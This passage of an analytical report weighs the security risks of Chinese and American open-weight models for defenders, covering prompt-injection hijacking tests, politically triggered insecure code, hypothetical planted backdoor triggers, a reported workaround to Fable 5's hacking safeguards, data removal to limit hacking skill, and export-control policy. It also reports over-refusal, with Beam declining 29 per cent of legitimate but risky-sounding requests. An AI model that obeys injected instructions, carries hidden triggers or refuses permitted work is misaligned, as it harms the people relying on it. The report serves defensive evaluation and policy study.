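NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited the evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

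In June 2026, Remler still applied the figure to DeepSeek-based agents in general, although it was for one model from one Chinese developer, and that model was by then about a year old.

CAISI's own test of GLM-5.2 the following month produced different results. The testers hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, using whichever of 31 publicly known attacks worked best on each model. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The testers then used software that tailors its attacks to a particular model over many rounds. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

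The American models ran with their hosts' filters on and GLM-5.2 ran with none, so the filters may explain some of the difference. The comparison is still fair for a company choosing between a hosted American model and a Chinese one on its own machines, since it would use them under those conditions. However, the tailored attacks covered only one task, and none of the tests used security logs.

American models also differed widely in a public competition. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models without the user noticing. Every model failed at least once. Attempts succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 4.8 per cent against Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest rate of all. Open-weight models were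 generally more vulnerable than the Claude and GPT families.

Even the lowest rate is only limited reassurance, because an attacker can write to a log as often as they like. If each attempt had a 0.5 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 500 would have about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers would succeed less often than this, because they could not see the agent's conversation before writing their attacks, as the competitors could.

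The newest comparison comes from Reflection AI, the American developer of Beam. It planted one standard message, written to look as if it came from the user, in material that agents read during two sets of tasks. It then repeated the tests after telling the agents to treat such material as data and never as instructions.

| Model | Country | Hijacked without the warning (two tests) | With the warning |
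|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 0.1%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 0.0%, 0.2% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | United States | 1.2%, 4.6% | 0.3%, 2.3% |
| Beam | United States | 3.1%, 3.6% | 0.3%, 0.0% |
| Muse Glimmer | United States | 3.0%, 17.0% | 0.0%, 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 17.9%, 10.0% | 0.5%, 0.7% |
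| gpt-oss-120b | United States | 32.5%, 38.6% | 5.2%, 11.6% |

This result is more believable because Reflection AI, which markets Beam as a Western open model, had reason to want the opposite. DeepSeek's two entries show how much a model can change between versions, so a defender learns more from a test of the exact version it plans to run than from the developer's nationality.

The test used a single attack from a public benchmark, so developers could have trained their models to resist it. A score of zero may not predict how a model would fare against an attacker who adapts. Reflection AI had outside testers attack Beam with software that could try up to 200 times per scenario. Single attempts rarely worked, but with repeated attempts the software succeeded in most scenarios.

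Open weights also let attackers practise. Someone who knows which model a company runs can download it and test hidden instructions in private until one works. The attacker may not even need the same model. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks which had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models tested 44 to 81 per cent of the time. A disclosure rule under discussion in Washington would require companies to name their models in public, which would make such practice a little easier. All of this applies to American open models too.

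### Political triggers

A model can write insecure code even when no one is attacking it. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code for 50 tasks, varying the description of the customer in ways that had nothing to do with the task. Security flaws appeared in 19 per cent of the code when there was no description, and in 27.2 per cent when the customer was described as an industrial control system in Tibet.

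CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but by its own figures it is 43 per cent. It collected 250 answers for each of 121 combinations of words, so the result for any one combination is uncertain by several percentage points, and a few large differences would occur by chance. Mentions of Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China) and of Uyghurs also made the code less secure, and this pattern is better evidence than the Tibet figure alone.

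DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some cases its reasoning included a plan for a full answer before it refused. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights with no outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights, and running the model locally wouldn't prevent them.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things in general. Whatever the cause, a Tibetan charity that uses the insecure code faces much the same risk.

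The study covers one model from January 2025 and one kind of work, so it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 or its successors analyse logs less thoroughly when a sensitive name appears. A defender can easily check this by replacing such names with neutral ones, running the analysis again and comparing the results. This would be sensible for exile groups, Taiwanese companies and anyone investigating hackers linked to the Chinese state.

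### Could anyone find a planted trigger?

A developer could also hide a trigger in the model, so that it behaves normally until it reads a particular phrase, then ignores an attack or recommends a harmful command. The trigger would be easy to use if the model analysed logs, since anyone who knew the phrase could type it into a login form and wait for the model to read the log entry.

Testing is a weak defence against hidden triggers. CrowdStrike points out that it found political triggers partly because they were easy to guess. But a trigger could be a secret phrase, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows ten thousand trillion four-word phrases, too many to test. A clean result on ordinary tests shows only that the tests didn't include the trigger. Having the weights lets researchers look inside the model for signs of a trigger, which they can't do with a closed model, but finding none wouldn't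 prove the model is safe from one.

The laws Remler describes would let the Chinese state ask a developer for such a trigger, but they aren't evidence that it has done so. A developer that agreed would also be taking a considerable risk, because the trigger would remain in every downloaded copy, where researchers could find it.

### If the developer stops publishing

A company cut off from new releases still has the weights it downloaded. Even a short delay in releasing new weights creates doubt about the licence terms. When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, it had not said what licence the weights would have, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, although GLM-5.2 had come with the permissive MIT licence.

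Remler argues that widespread use of Chinese models gives the Communist Party leverage over foreign companies. Many companies use them. The Reuters report *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (AsiaOne, 2026) says that the three most used models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese. The maker of Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, so it would have to redo a lot of work if it had to change supplier.

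A security team that uses a model to read logs is much less dependent on that model, because the team can put another one into the same software and test it on old incidents. Developers have the most leverage over customers of their hosted services, which they can switch off at once.

### What companies do about it

Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. The company told Reuters that it runs mostly American models, and that its few Chinese ones are open and run "only through approved US-based service providers". This keeps data away from Alibaba, but an outside company still handles the data.

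Thomson Reuters, which owns the news agency, also uses Qwen. The company runs the model entirely within its own infrastructure and says it has "substantially retrained" Qwen to meet its standards for safety, accuracy and neutrality. Retraining can correct a political bias that the company knows how to measure. It might also weaken a planted trigger, but the company could not easily confirm this.

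John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, says risks remain even when American companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure, AsiaOne reports. He and Andrew Garbarino, chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, opened an investigation this year and wrote to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. Moolenaar is right that running a model locally doesn't remove every risk, since neither hijacking nor political triggers depend on where the model runs. But hijacking is a risk with any model, and in the latest tests several American open models were easier to hijack than the best Chinese ones.

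Limiting what the model can do protects a security team most. Shah recommends giving an agent only the tools it needs, requiring a person to approve any command that changes a system, and checking commands before they run. An agent that can only read logs can't install malware, whether the bad instruction came from an attacker or from its own training. It can still write a false report, so Pandey and Bhujang would have the model cite the log fields behind any conclusion that an event was harmless, and have people review serious cases. Running a second model from another developer over the same log would also help, because the two are less likely to miss the same thing.

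### American open-weight substitutes

A company can also avoid the political and supply risks by choosing an American model. Three substantial ones appeared in 2026.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Measured against Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | June | 550 billion | 47.7 on a general index; Kimi K2.6 scored 53.9 |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | August | 30 billion | 35 on the index; Kimi K2.5 scored 36 and Qwen3.6 27B scored 38 |
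| Beam (Reflection AI) | Announced in October | 501 billion | 80.1% on command-line tasks; GLM-5.2 scored 81.0% and GLM-5.3 scored 88.2% |

The index scores come from Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) and *Muse Glimmer* (2026). The two sets are two months apart, so the scores are best compared within each row. The command-line scores come from Reflection AI's report on Beam.

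Nemotron 3 Ultra is the easiest of the three to inspect. Nvidia published the model's training data and methods along with the weights, according to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, from DeepLearning.AI. Researchers can search that data for planted material, which they can't do when a developer releases only the weights. The model can also take in up to a million tokens at once, which is useful for long logs.

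It was available to Hugging Face in July, five weeks after its release, but may not have been good enough. In Reflection AI's hijacking tests, it completed only 61 and 22 per cent of the tasks when nobody was attacking it, while GLM-5.3 completed 94 and 85 per cent. Reflection AI ran all the models in its own agent software, which may not have suited some of them.

Muse Glimmer is the realistic choice for a company with modest hardware. It is close in size to Qwen3.6 27B and scores only slightly lower than that small Chinese model, which a reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked about.

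Beam is the closest match for GLM-5.2. The two score within a point of each other on command-line work and on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, though GLM-5.2 does better on expert-level academic questions. Reflection AI announced Beam four months after Z.AI released GLM-5.2, and by then GLM-5.3 was well ahead of both. Beam beat the other Western open models on Reflection AI's hacking challenges but trailed the strongest open models overall. Hacking ability matters to defenders because analysing an exploit takes some of the same skill as writing one.

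The American models are also more likely to refuse. In Reflection AI's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 89 per cent of harmful hacking requests, Muse Glimmer 88 per cent and Nemotron 3 Ultra 83 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 65 per cent for GLM-5.3. Across all the subjects tested, Beam failed to help with 29 per cent of requests that were legitimate but sounded risky, as incident responders' requests often do. A team that picks Beam to avoid a Chinese model should therefore test it on old attack logs first.

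## Limiting models before release: Kimi K3.1 Pro and China's draft export controls

A company that downloads a Chinese model can choose how to run it, but the developer has already decided what the model learned. On 23 October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI said it had deliberately made its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking. A week earlier, the Chinese government had published draft export controls that cover AI technology for writing malware and finding software flaws. Both steps concern the period before a model's weights are public, when someone can still change the model or hold it back.

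### What Moonshot removed

Kimi K3.1 Pro is built on Kimi K3, which British and American testers in July placed well behind the best American models at hacking. Moonshot AI says in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* that it gave the new model far more post-training, the stage in which a developer improves a finished base model, across hundreds of kinds of task.

As this training grew, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training text and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Mid-training is a stage between the initial training and post-training, and in reinforcement learning a model practises tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

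Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. That is hard to reconcile with the security tasks, which someone must have added to the training mix or at least left in it.

Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to the Reuters story *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). The company said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot promised to release the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face. Customers had been using the hosted version for less than two weeks.

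### How much hacking ability remained

Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of exploit writing. The tasks use recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with the software's protections switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the target run code the model chooses.

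Moonshot also tested a version of K3.1 Pro trained without the removal, a comparison that developers rarely publish. The scores come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% | 18 |
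| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

The version trained without the removal scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3, and the released version scored 47.7 points higher. So the removal prevented about a sixth of the improvement.

All four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21, so the test probably has 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. If it has 21, the two versions of K3.1 Pro are only two tasks apart. A difference that small could easily be chance, so it can't establish that the removal had any effect, although Maier thinks the comparison shows "a measurable but limited effect".

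An attacker can also keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the scores would imply a chance of about 54 per cent per attempt without the removal and 42 per cent with it. Either version would then have a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so some would stay out of reach, but a moderate cut in the success rate does little to stop a patient attacker. By Moonshot's own figures, anyone who wanted a model slightly better at writing exploits could also use DeepSeek's instead.

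Outsiders can't repeat the comparison unless Moonshot shares the unreleased version. Without it, they can only measure the released model's capabilities. AISI found that K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, making it the first open-weight model to reach that level. It also refused none of the tasks, and Faisal reports a cost of about $42 per successful run. AISI tested the model through Moonshot's hosted service, so the results apply to the downloadable weights only if the service runs the same model.

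AISI's result is consistent with Moonshot's promise to stay behind the frontier, since Mythos 5 dates from June. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 because of its hacking abilities, so Moonshot can keep its promise and still release an open-weight model that gives everyone abilities a closed developer restricts. Moonshot's limit will also rise whenever a closed developer releases a stronger model.

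### How removing data differs from training refusals

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. To predict a page about a software flaw, it has to learn something about how such flaws work, and its weights store that knowledge along with everything else it learns.

Refusal training comes later. It changes when the model uses its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place, so training the model on a small number of new examples can undo it.

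If the developer removes dangerous pages from the training data, the model never learns what was on them. To add that knowledge later, an attacker has to gather suitable text and pay for enough training for the model to learn it. Adding a skill takes more work than adding facts, because a model that has never practised building exploits needs vulnerable programs to practise on and software that checks whether each attempt worked.

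That takes much more work than undoing refusals, but it is possible. Z.AI made GLM-5.3 far better at hacking than GLM-5.2 by further training the same base model. Public benchmarks such as ExploitBench make the work easier because they package real flaws with automatic checks, which developers can use to train models as well as test them.

### The "Deep Ignorance" experiment

The best evidence that removal can last comes from biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, varying how strictly it filtered out text that could help someone make a biological weapon. Each complete version was trained on about 550 billion tokens.

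The strictest filter used only a list of suspicious terms. It removed 8.42 per cent of the documents from the main part of training and 9.36 per cent from the final part. Most of these were probably harmless, since harmless documents such as vaccine studies can contain the same terms as dangerous ones. The weaker filters also used a small language model to check the flagged documents and kept those it classified as safe.

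The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and the filtering did not measurably harm their unrelated abilities. But 300 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can withstand a modest effort to undo it, but gives little evidence about whether it would withstand a state or company that can afford much more training.

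The researchers got the most resistant version by combining the strictest filter with safeguards they added in later training, so a developer can use both methods. Moonshot may have trained K3.1 Pro to refuse harmful requests more often as well as removing data, although AISI's test suggests that any such training had little effect.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, and an agent with a search tool can find such information itself. Web search helped gpt-oss in OpenAI's worst-case test, even though the company had filtered some hazardous biology out of the training data.

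The result also may not hold for a much larger model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the model in the experiment, and may be better at using the remaining material to infer what a filter removed.

Moonshot's result is newer and less encouraging, but it isn't a fair test of the same method. *Deep Ignorance* filtered the data from the start of training, while Moonshot started from Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the exploit tasks. Filtering later training data can stop a model from learning more, but it doesn't remove capabilities the base model already has. To replicate the experiment, Moonshot would have had to retrain a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch. A developer who wants the stronger protection has to decide on it before the most expensive part of the work.

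### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

The most dangerous knowledge in biology is fairly specialised and most customers never need it, but hacking draws mainly on ordinary programming knowledge. Suppose a program crashes when someone opens a file with a very long name. To fix it, a programmer has to reproduce the crash and find where the name overruns the memory set aside for it. An attacker starts with the same two steps, then chooses a file name that uses the overrun to take control of the program.

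A filter can remove guides to that last step, but a model that is very good at the earlier steps may work out the last one itself, especially with a hint and several attempts. That might be why K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of its improvement, though Moonshot's filter may also have missed a lot of security material.

Useful information to put in a model's prompt is also easier to find for hacking, because projects publish their fixes and security researchers may explain in detail how to exploit a flaw. A model that never saw any of this in training can read it during an attack.

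A deeper cut would probably make the model worse at coding, one of its main selling points. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot reports 65.7 per cent for K3.1 Pro and 66.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, a leading closed model. Moonshot therefore has a strong commercial reason to remove as little as it can.

### What defenders lose

Removing training data affects everyone who uses the weights. The removal lasts because it is hard to reverse, and it is as hard for incident responders to reverse as for criminals. Defenders can train away a model's refusals, but if the model doesn't understand a piece of malware, they have to teach it, and few security teams have the data or the money to do that.

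Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A model that couldn't find flaws would be little use for this. At 81 per cent on Moonshot's test, K3.1 Pro can still help attackers find flaws, so it can probably still help defenders find them too.

A developer could reduce the conflict by training two versions, publishing the weaker one and offering the stronger one to vetted defenders through a hosted service. That would give defenders an advantage that an ordinary open release can't, but it wouldn't help a company that has to keep its evidence on its own machines.

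### What China's draft would control

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of technologies that companies cannot export or need a licence to export. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the official announcement, says 23 of them concern AI. The others concern biomedicine and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment.

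The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and alter it, which can help malware avoid detection. Exports of technology that uses AI to help find software flaws would need a licence. The commerce ministry explained both rules in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua. The distinction between the two technologies is sensible, because defenders have to find flaws but seldom need malware that keeps changing.

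The ministry's spokesperson said such technology could help people attack critical infrastructure, defence companies and government systems, and could endanger both China and other countries if non-state groups obtained it. The draft would also ban exports of the core technology behind large models trained on sensitive national data, and behind AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence and government, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

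A registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final list comes into force, companies must register before they export any of the 40 technologies. They must tell the government who will receive the technology, where it is going, what it is for and its approximate sale price, but the rule does not require them to get permission. It covers sales, licences, changes that put a technology under foreign control, and exports already under way.

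### Would the controls reach published weights?

The draft is lenient towards open releases. It treats the different ways of supplying AI technology abroad as follows:

| How the technology reaches people abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| It is already public, through open-source release or academic papers | Not controlled |
| A company releases controlled AI technology as open source | Automatic licence or similar easing |
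| A company installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Controlled, but may get an automatic licence |
| A company installs a restricted model locally abroad in other ways | Controlled |
| Foreign users reach a restricted model through an API, app or website | Not controlled |

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports that the draft covers overseas deployment but not API access. The ministry says an automatic licence would let a company export almost as soon as it had reported the export.

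A Chinese developer could therefore probably still publish the weights of a model that is good at finding flaws. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro within three weeks of the draft, which suggests that neither the draft nor the interim registration rule was a serious obstacle.

The ban on malware technology is harder to interpret, because neither the announcement nor the ministry's explanation says how officials would classify a general-purpose model. K3.1 Pro can write working exploits, so it can presumably also write malicious code. The ban would stop most strong coding models from leaving China if it covers any model that can write such code, but it would hardly affect general models if it covers only specialised tools. The narrower reading is more likely, because the ministry called the controls narrow and said that companies could still export the vast majority of AI technology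 freely.

If the draft aims to prevent misuse, exempting hosted services makes sense, because the provider can see requests and ban users. But the draft should then be stricter about releasing a model to everyone, including criminals, than about installing it for one identifiable foreign customer, and it does the opposite. This makes more sense as industrial policy, since a private installation gives one foreign company an advantage, while open releases attract users and developers around the world to Chinese technology.

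The exemptions preserve the two ways foreign defenders already use Chinese models. Z.AI's scanning service OpenVuln would probably fall outside the controls because Z.AI hosts it, and security teams could still download new weights. The draft would mainly affect foreign companies that want a Chinese developer to install a restricted model privately for them.

### Promoting open models or limiting them

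Beijing has reasons both to want open releases and to fear them. The commerce ministry says it wants to support open-source AI and help developing countries build up their own abilities, and it promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Open weights serve those aims because a foreign university or start-up can build on a Chinese model without paying for access.

In July, Shen (2026) reported on how China was weighing the security risks of open-weight models. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen that as these models approached the cyber and biological risks of Claude Mythos, China might decide, as the United States had, that they were too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

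The October draft recognises the danger Witzke described, but for now it makes open release one of the easiest ways to export controlled technology. K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, came out under that policy. If officials change their minds, the draft would make it simple for them to stop licensing some open releases automatically and examine them individually instead.

Chinese officials and state media also give different reasons for controls. The ministry's explanation begins with misuse and keeping AI under human control. Analysts quoted in Global Times talk mainly about keeping core technology from other countries, and the list includes designs for advanced AI chips and methods of making solar cells. The draft leaves the weights of China's best hacking models largely unrestricted, although a government worried about criminals would look at those first. If it were worried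 about losing its lead, it would start by guarding training methods and chip designs.

### What Chinese action can reach

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. A foreign government can forbid its own companies to use them and pressure the websites and cloud services within its reach, but it can't decide what goes into the models or stop a Chinese company from publishing them elsewhere. Pressure on cloud services is also limited because TechNode reports that Huawei has announced support for K3.1 Pro on its own AI systems, which lets users run the model without American chips.

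A change that a Chinese developer makes to a model before release applies to every user, including attackers in countries that ignore American law. Chinese regulators have authority over the companies and can delay a release or demand tests before anyone has a copy of the model. Foreign governments can contribute at this stage only if the developer lets them, as Moonshot did when British and American testers examined Kimi K3 before its weights were public.

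Even if Moonshot's removal worked exactly as intended, it couldn't take much from attackers while DeepSeek's model is available. A Chinese rule could bind both companies, which is the strongest argument for regulation over voluntary restraint. It might also keep cautious companies from losing customers to less cautious Chinese competitors.

Such a rule wouldn't protect other countries from the Chinese state. Moonshot trained a version of K3.1 Pro without the removal and could presumably still use it. The intelligence law Remler describes would let the state ask for that version. Export controls don't restrict hackers inside China either.

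A Chinese rule also wouldn't bind developers elsewhere. In early December, Raschka estimated that Amazon's open-weight Ergo was about three months behind K3.1 Pro in general ability. If the gap in hacking ability is similar, and American companies keep publishing weights, even a complete halt to Chinese releases would set attackers back by only about three months at first. The delay would grow only if American open models improved more slowly than Chinese ones would have.

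## Measures considered in Washington and what each would restrict

The US government can't control what Chinese developers publish, and most of the measures it has considered for Chinese open-weight models would restrict the Americans who use them. Its most drastic AI export order of 2026 restricted two closed American models.

### The June order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The Commerce Department's letter of Friday 12 June required Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived and including its own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that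 a US official confirmed the letter.

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) call this the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than chips. They argue that such a ban denies most engineers at the leading labs access to their own models, because up to 70 per cent of the technical staff are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, because some foreign-born engineers are US citizens.

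The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's hacking safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said a demonstration had found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. If its description is accurate, though, the government was worried about a kind of request that defenders make every day.

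Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It objected that this order did not follow a transparent process set out in law, and argued that developers could hardly release anything if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall.

The administration reversed the export ban in stages. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reported on 27 June that the administration was now controlling which companies could use Anthropic's new models, and that OpenAI had agreed to let it screen the users of its own new model. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to further safeguards, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*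 (Cody, 2026). Cody thinks the order was hard to sustain while customers could get comparable abilities elsewhere.

The order lasted 18 days. Hugging Face gave Fable its attack log about two weeks after the order ended, so the further safeguards may have contributed to the refusals. However, Fable's filters had been strict from the start.

### Why export law leaves published weights alone

Earlier administrations had considered controlling open weights and decided against it. In a July 2024 report, the NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models and prepare to act, but not restrict them yet. On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published a rule requiring export licences for the weights of the most advanced models, except weights that anyone could download. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, days before companies had to comply.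 Its AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged American developers to release open models.

The exemption followed the principle that American export regulations generally don't cover freely published software (Stout, 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). A licence controls who receives something, so it makes little sense for a file that everyone can already get.

Under this principle, the government cut off two models in June even though their developer could monitor and ban users. The next day, Z.AI released GLM-5.2, but it could not monitor or ban people who downloaded the model. Graylin and Rosenwasser present the release as a response to the order, but Z.AI must have trained the model well before the order, which could have affected only the release's timing and marketing.

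A government could instead require developers to get a licence before publishing a model's weights. A Just Security article on software export bans objects that developers would then have to check who their users are, which would end open access, and that export controls do little about misuse at home. A licence requirement might also be unconstitutional if weights count as speech, because American courts rarely let the government forbid speech in advance. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether they do, and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case they do.

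### Where export controls can still work

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers have started publishing weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". For an American model, the obvious chokepoint is the moment before publication, when the developer holds the only copy. For a Chinese model, the United States controls only some of the inputs, chiefly advanced chips and access to the American models that Chinese developers learn from.

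In November, the administration issued rules restricting remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rules seem to address arrangements like the one Kratsios described in July, when he accused Moonshot of using export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand to build Kimi K3.

The control affects only future models, so it can't stop anyone from downloading existing ones. If it works, it delays the next strong open-weight model, which gives defenders more time before it appears but also makes those who rely on Chinese releases wait longer for their next model.

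Stout doubts that the delay would last. According to research he cites, a 2007 American export rule reduced China's imports of the targeted goods at first, but the affected Chinese firms then spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies. Even a temporary delay would help defenders somewhat, though.

### The options for Chinese models

In July 2026, Axios reported that administration officials wanted to discourage Americans from using Chinese models without banning them. One source called this approach "slower and more durable" than a ban, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The table compares the measures that officials and members of Congress have considered.

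| Measure | Proposed by | Latest known status | Would it stop a foreign attacker's download? | Cost to an American defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce Department, Treasury secretary | Z.AI listed since January 2025; no listings over distillation | No | Small, mostly legal caution |
| Sanctions over distillation | Treasury secretary | Threatened in July, not imposed | No | Loss of Chinese hosted services, perhaps some American ones |
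| Procurement bans | Members of Congress | Bills, not law in mid-October | No | High for agencies and their suppliers |
| Liability or supply-chain rules for hosts | Administration officials | Earlier drafts shelved | Only from American sites | High for companies without their own hardware |
| Security warnings | Intelligence and cyber officials, think tanks | CAISI publishes tests; wider warnings proposed | No | Low, and possibly a benefit |
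| Public disclosure | Treasury and White House science office | Under discussion in November | No | Embarrassment, and a hint to attackers |

### The Entity List

Suppliers need a licence to provide specified American goods, software or technology to companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Commerce considered adding several Chinese AI developers in 2025. On 22 July 2026, hours after Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that new listings were "on the table". Two days later, Uren thought some listings seemed certain. But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that there had been no new listings.

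As Stout points out, a listing restricts what Americans can send to a company and doesn't prevent them from downloading its models. ChinaTechNews is wrong to say that a listing would effectively block Americans from using the company's technology without a licence.

Z.AI's record supports Stout's view. The company has been on the list since January 2025 and has since released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Nvidia, an American company, distributed the copy of GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used. A listing may make it harder for a developer to buy chips, but it didn't keep Z.AI from building the summer's strongest open-weight model for hacking.

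### Sanctions over distillation

Bessent also said sanctions were possible if distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property. Sanctions could bar Americans from doing any business with a company. The accusations extend beyond Moonshot. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies acknowledged that distillation is also a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

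If a company were sanctioned, foreign attackers could still download its weights as easily as before, and Americans probably could too. Stout argues that a ban on a free model file would conflict with the exemption for informational materials in the main sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the restrictions on TikTok in 2020.

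Many American users also have no business relationship with Chinese developers that sanctions could cut off. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one.

The largest American cloud companies are an exception. GLM-5.3's licence requires them to pass a security review by Z.AI before they sell access to the model. If sanctions barred them from dealing with Z.AI, they could not complete the review or legally host the model. Defenders would then lose some of the hosts best able to offer it safely, but attackers with their own machines could still run it.

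Sanctions could still help by slowing later models if they discouraged distillation. But the companies whose models are being copied can act more directly. Anthropic had earlier traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese laboratories, which had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In October, according to Zhou, the company said that new defences had cut the amount of reasoning text outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges that these defences may disrupt some legitimate users. Because its filters already keep most advanced hacking out of Claude's answers, ending distillation might slow Chinese models' general progress more than their progress in hacking.

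### Procurement bans

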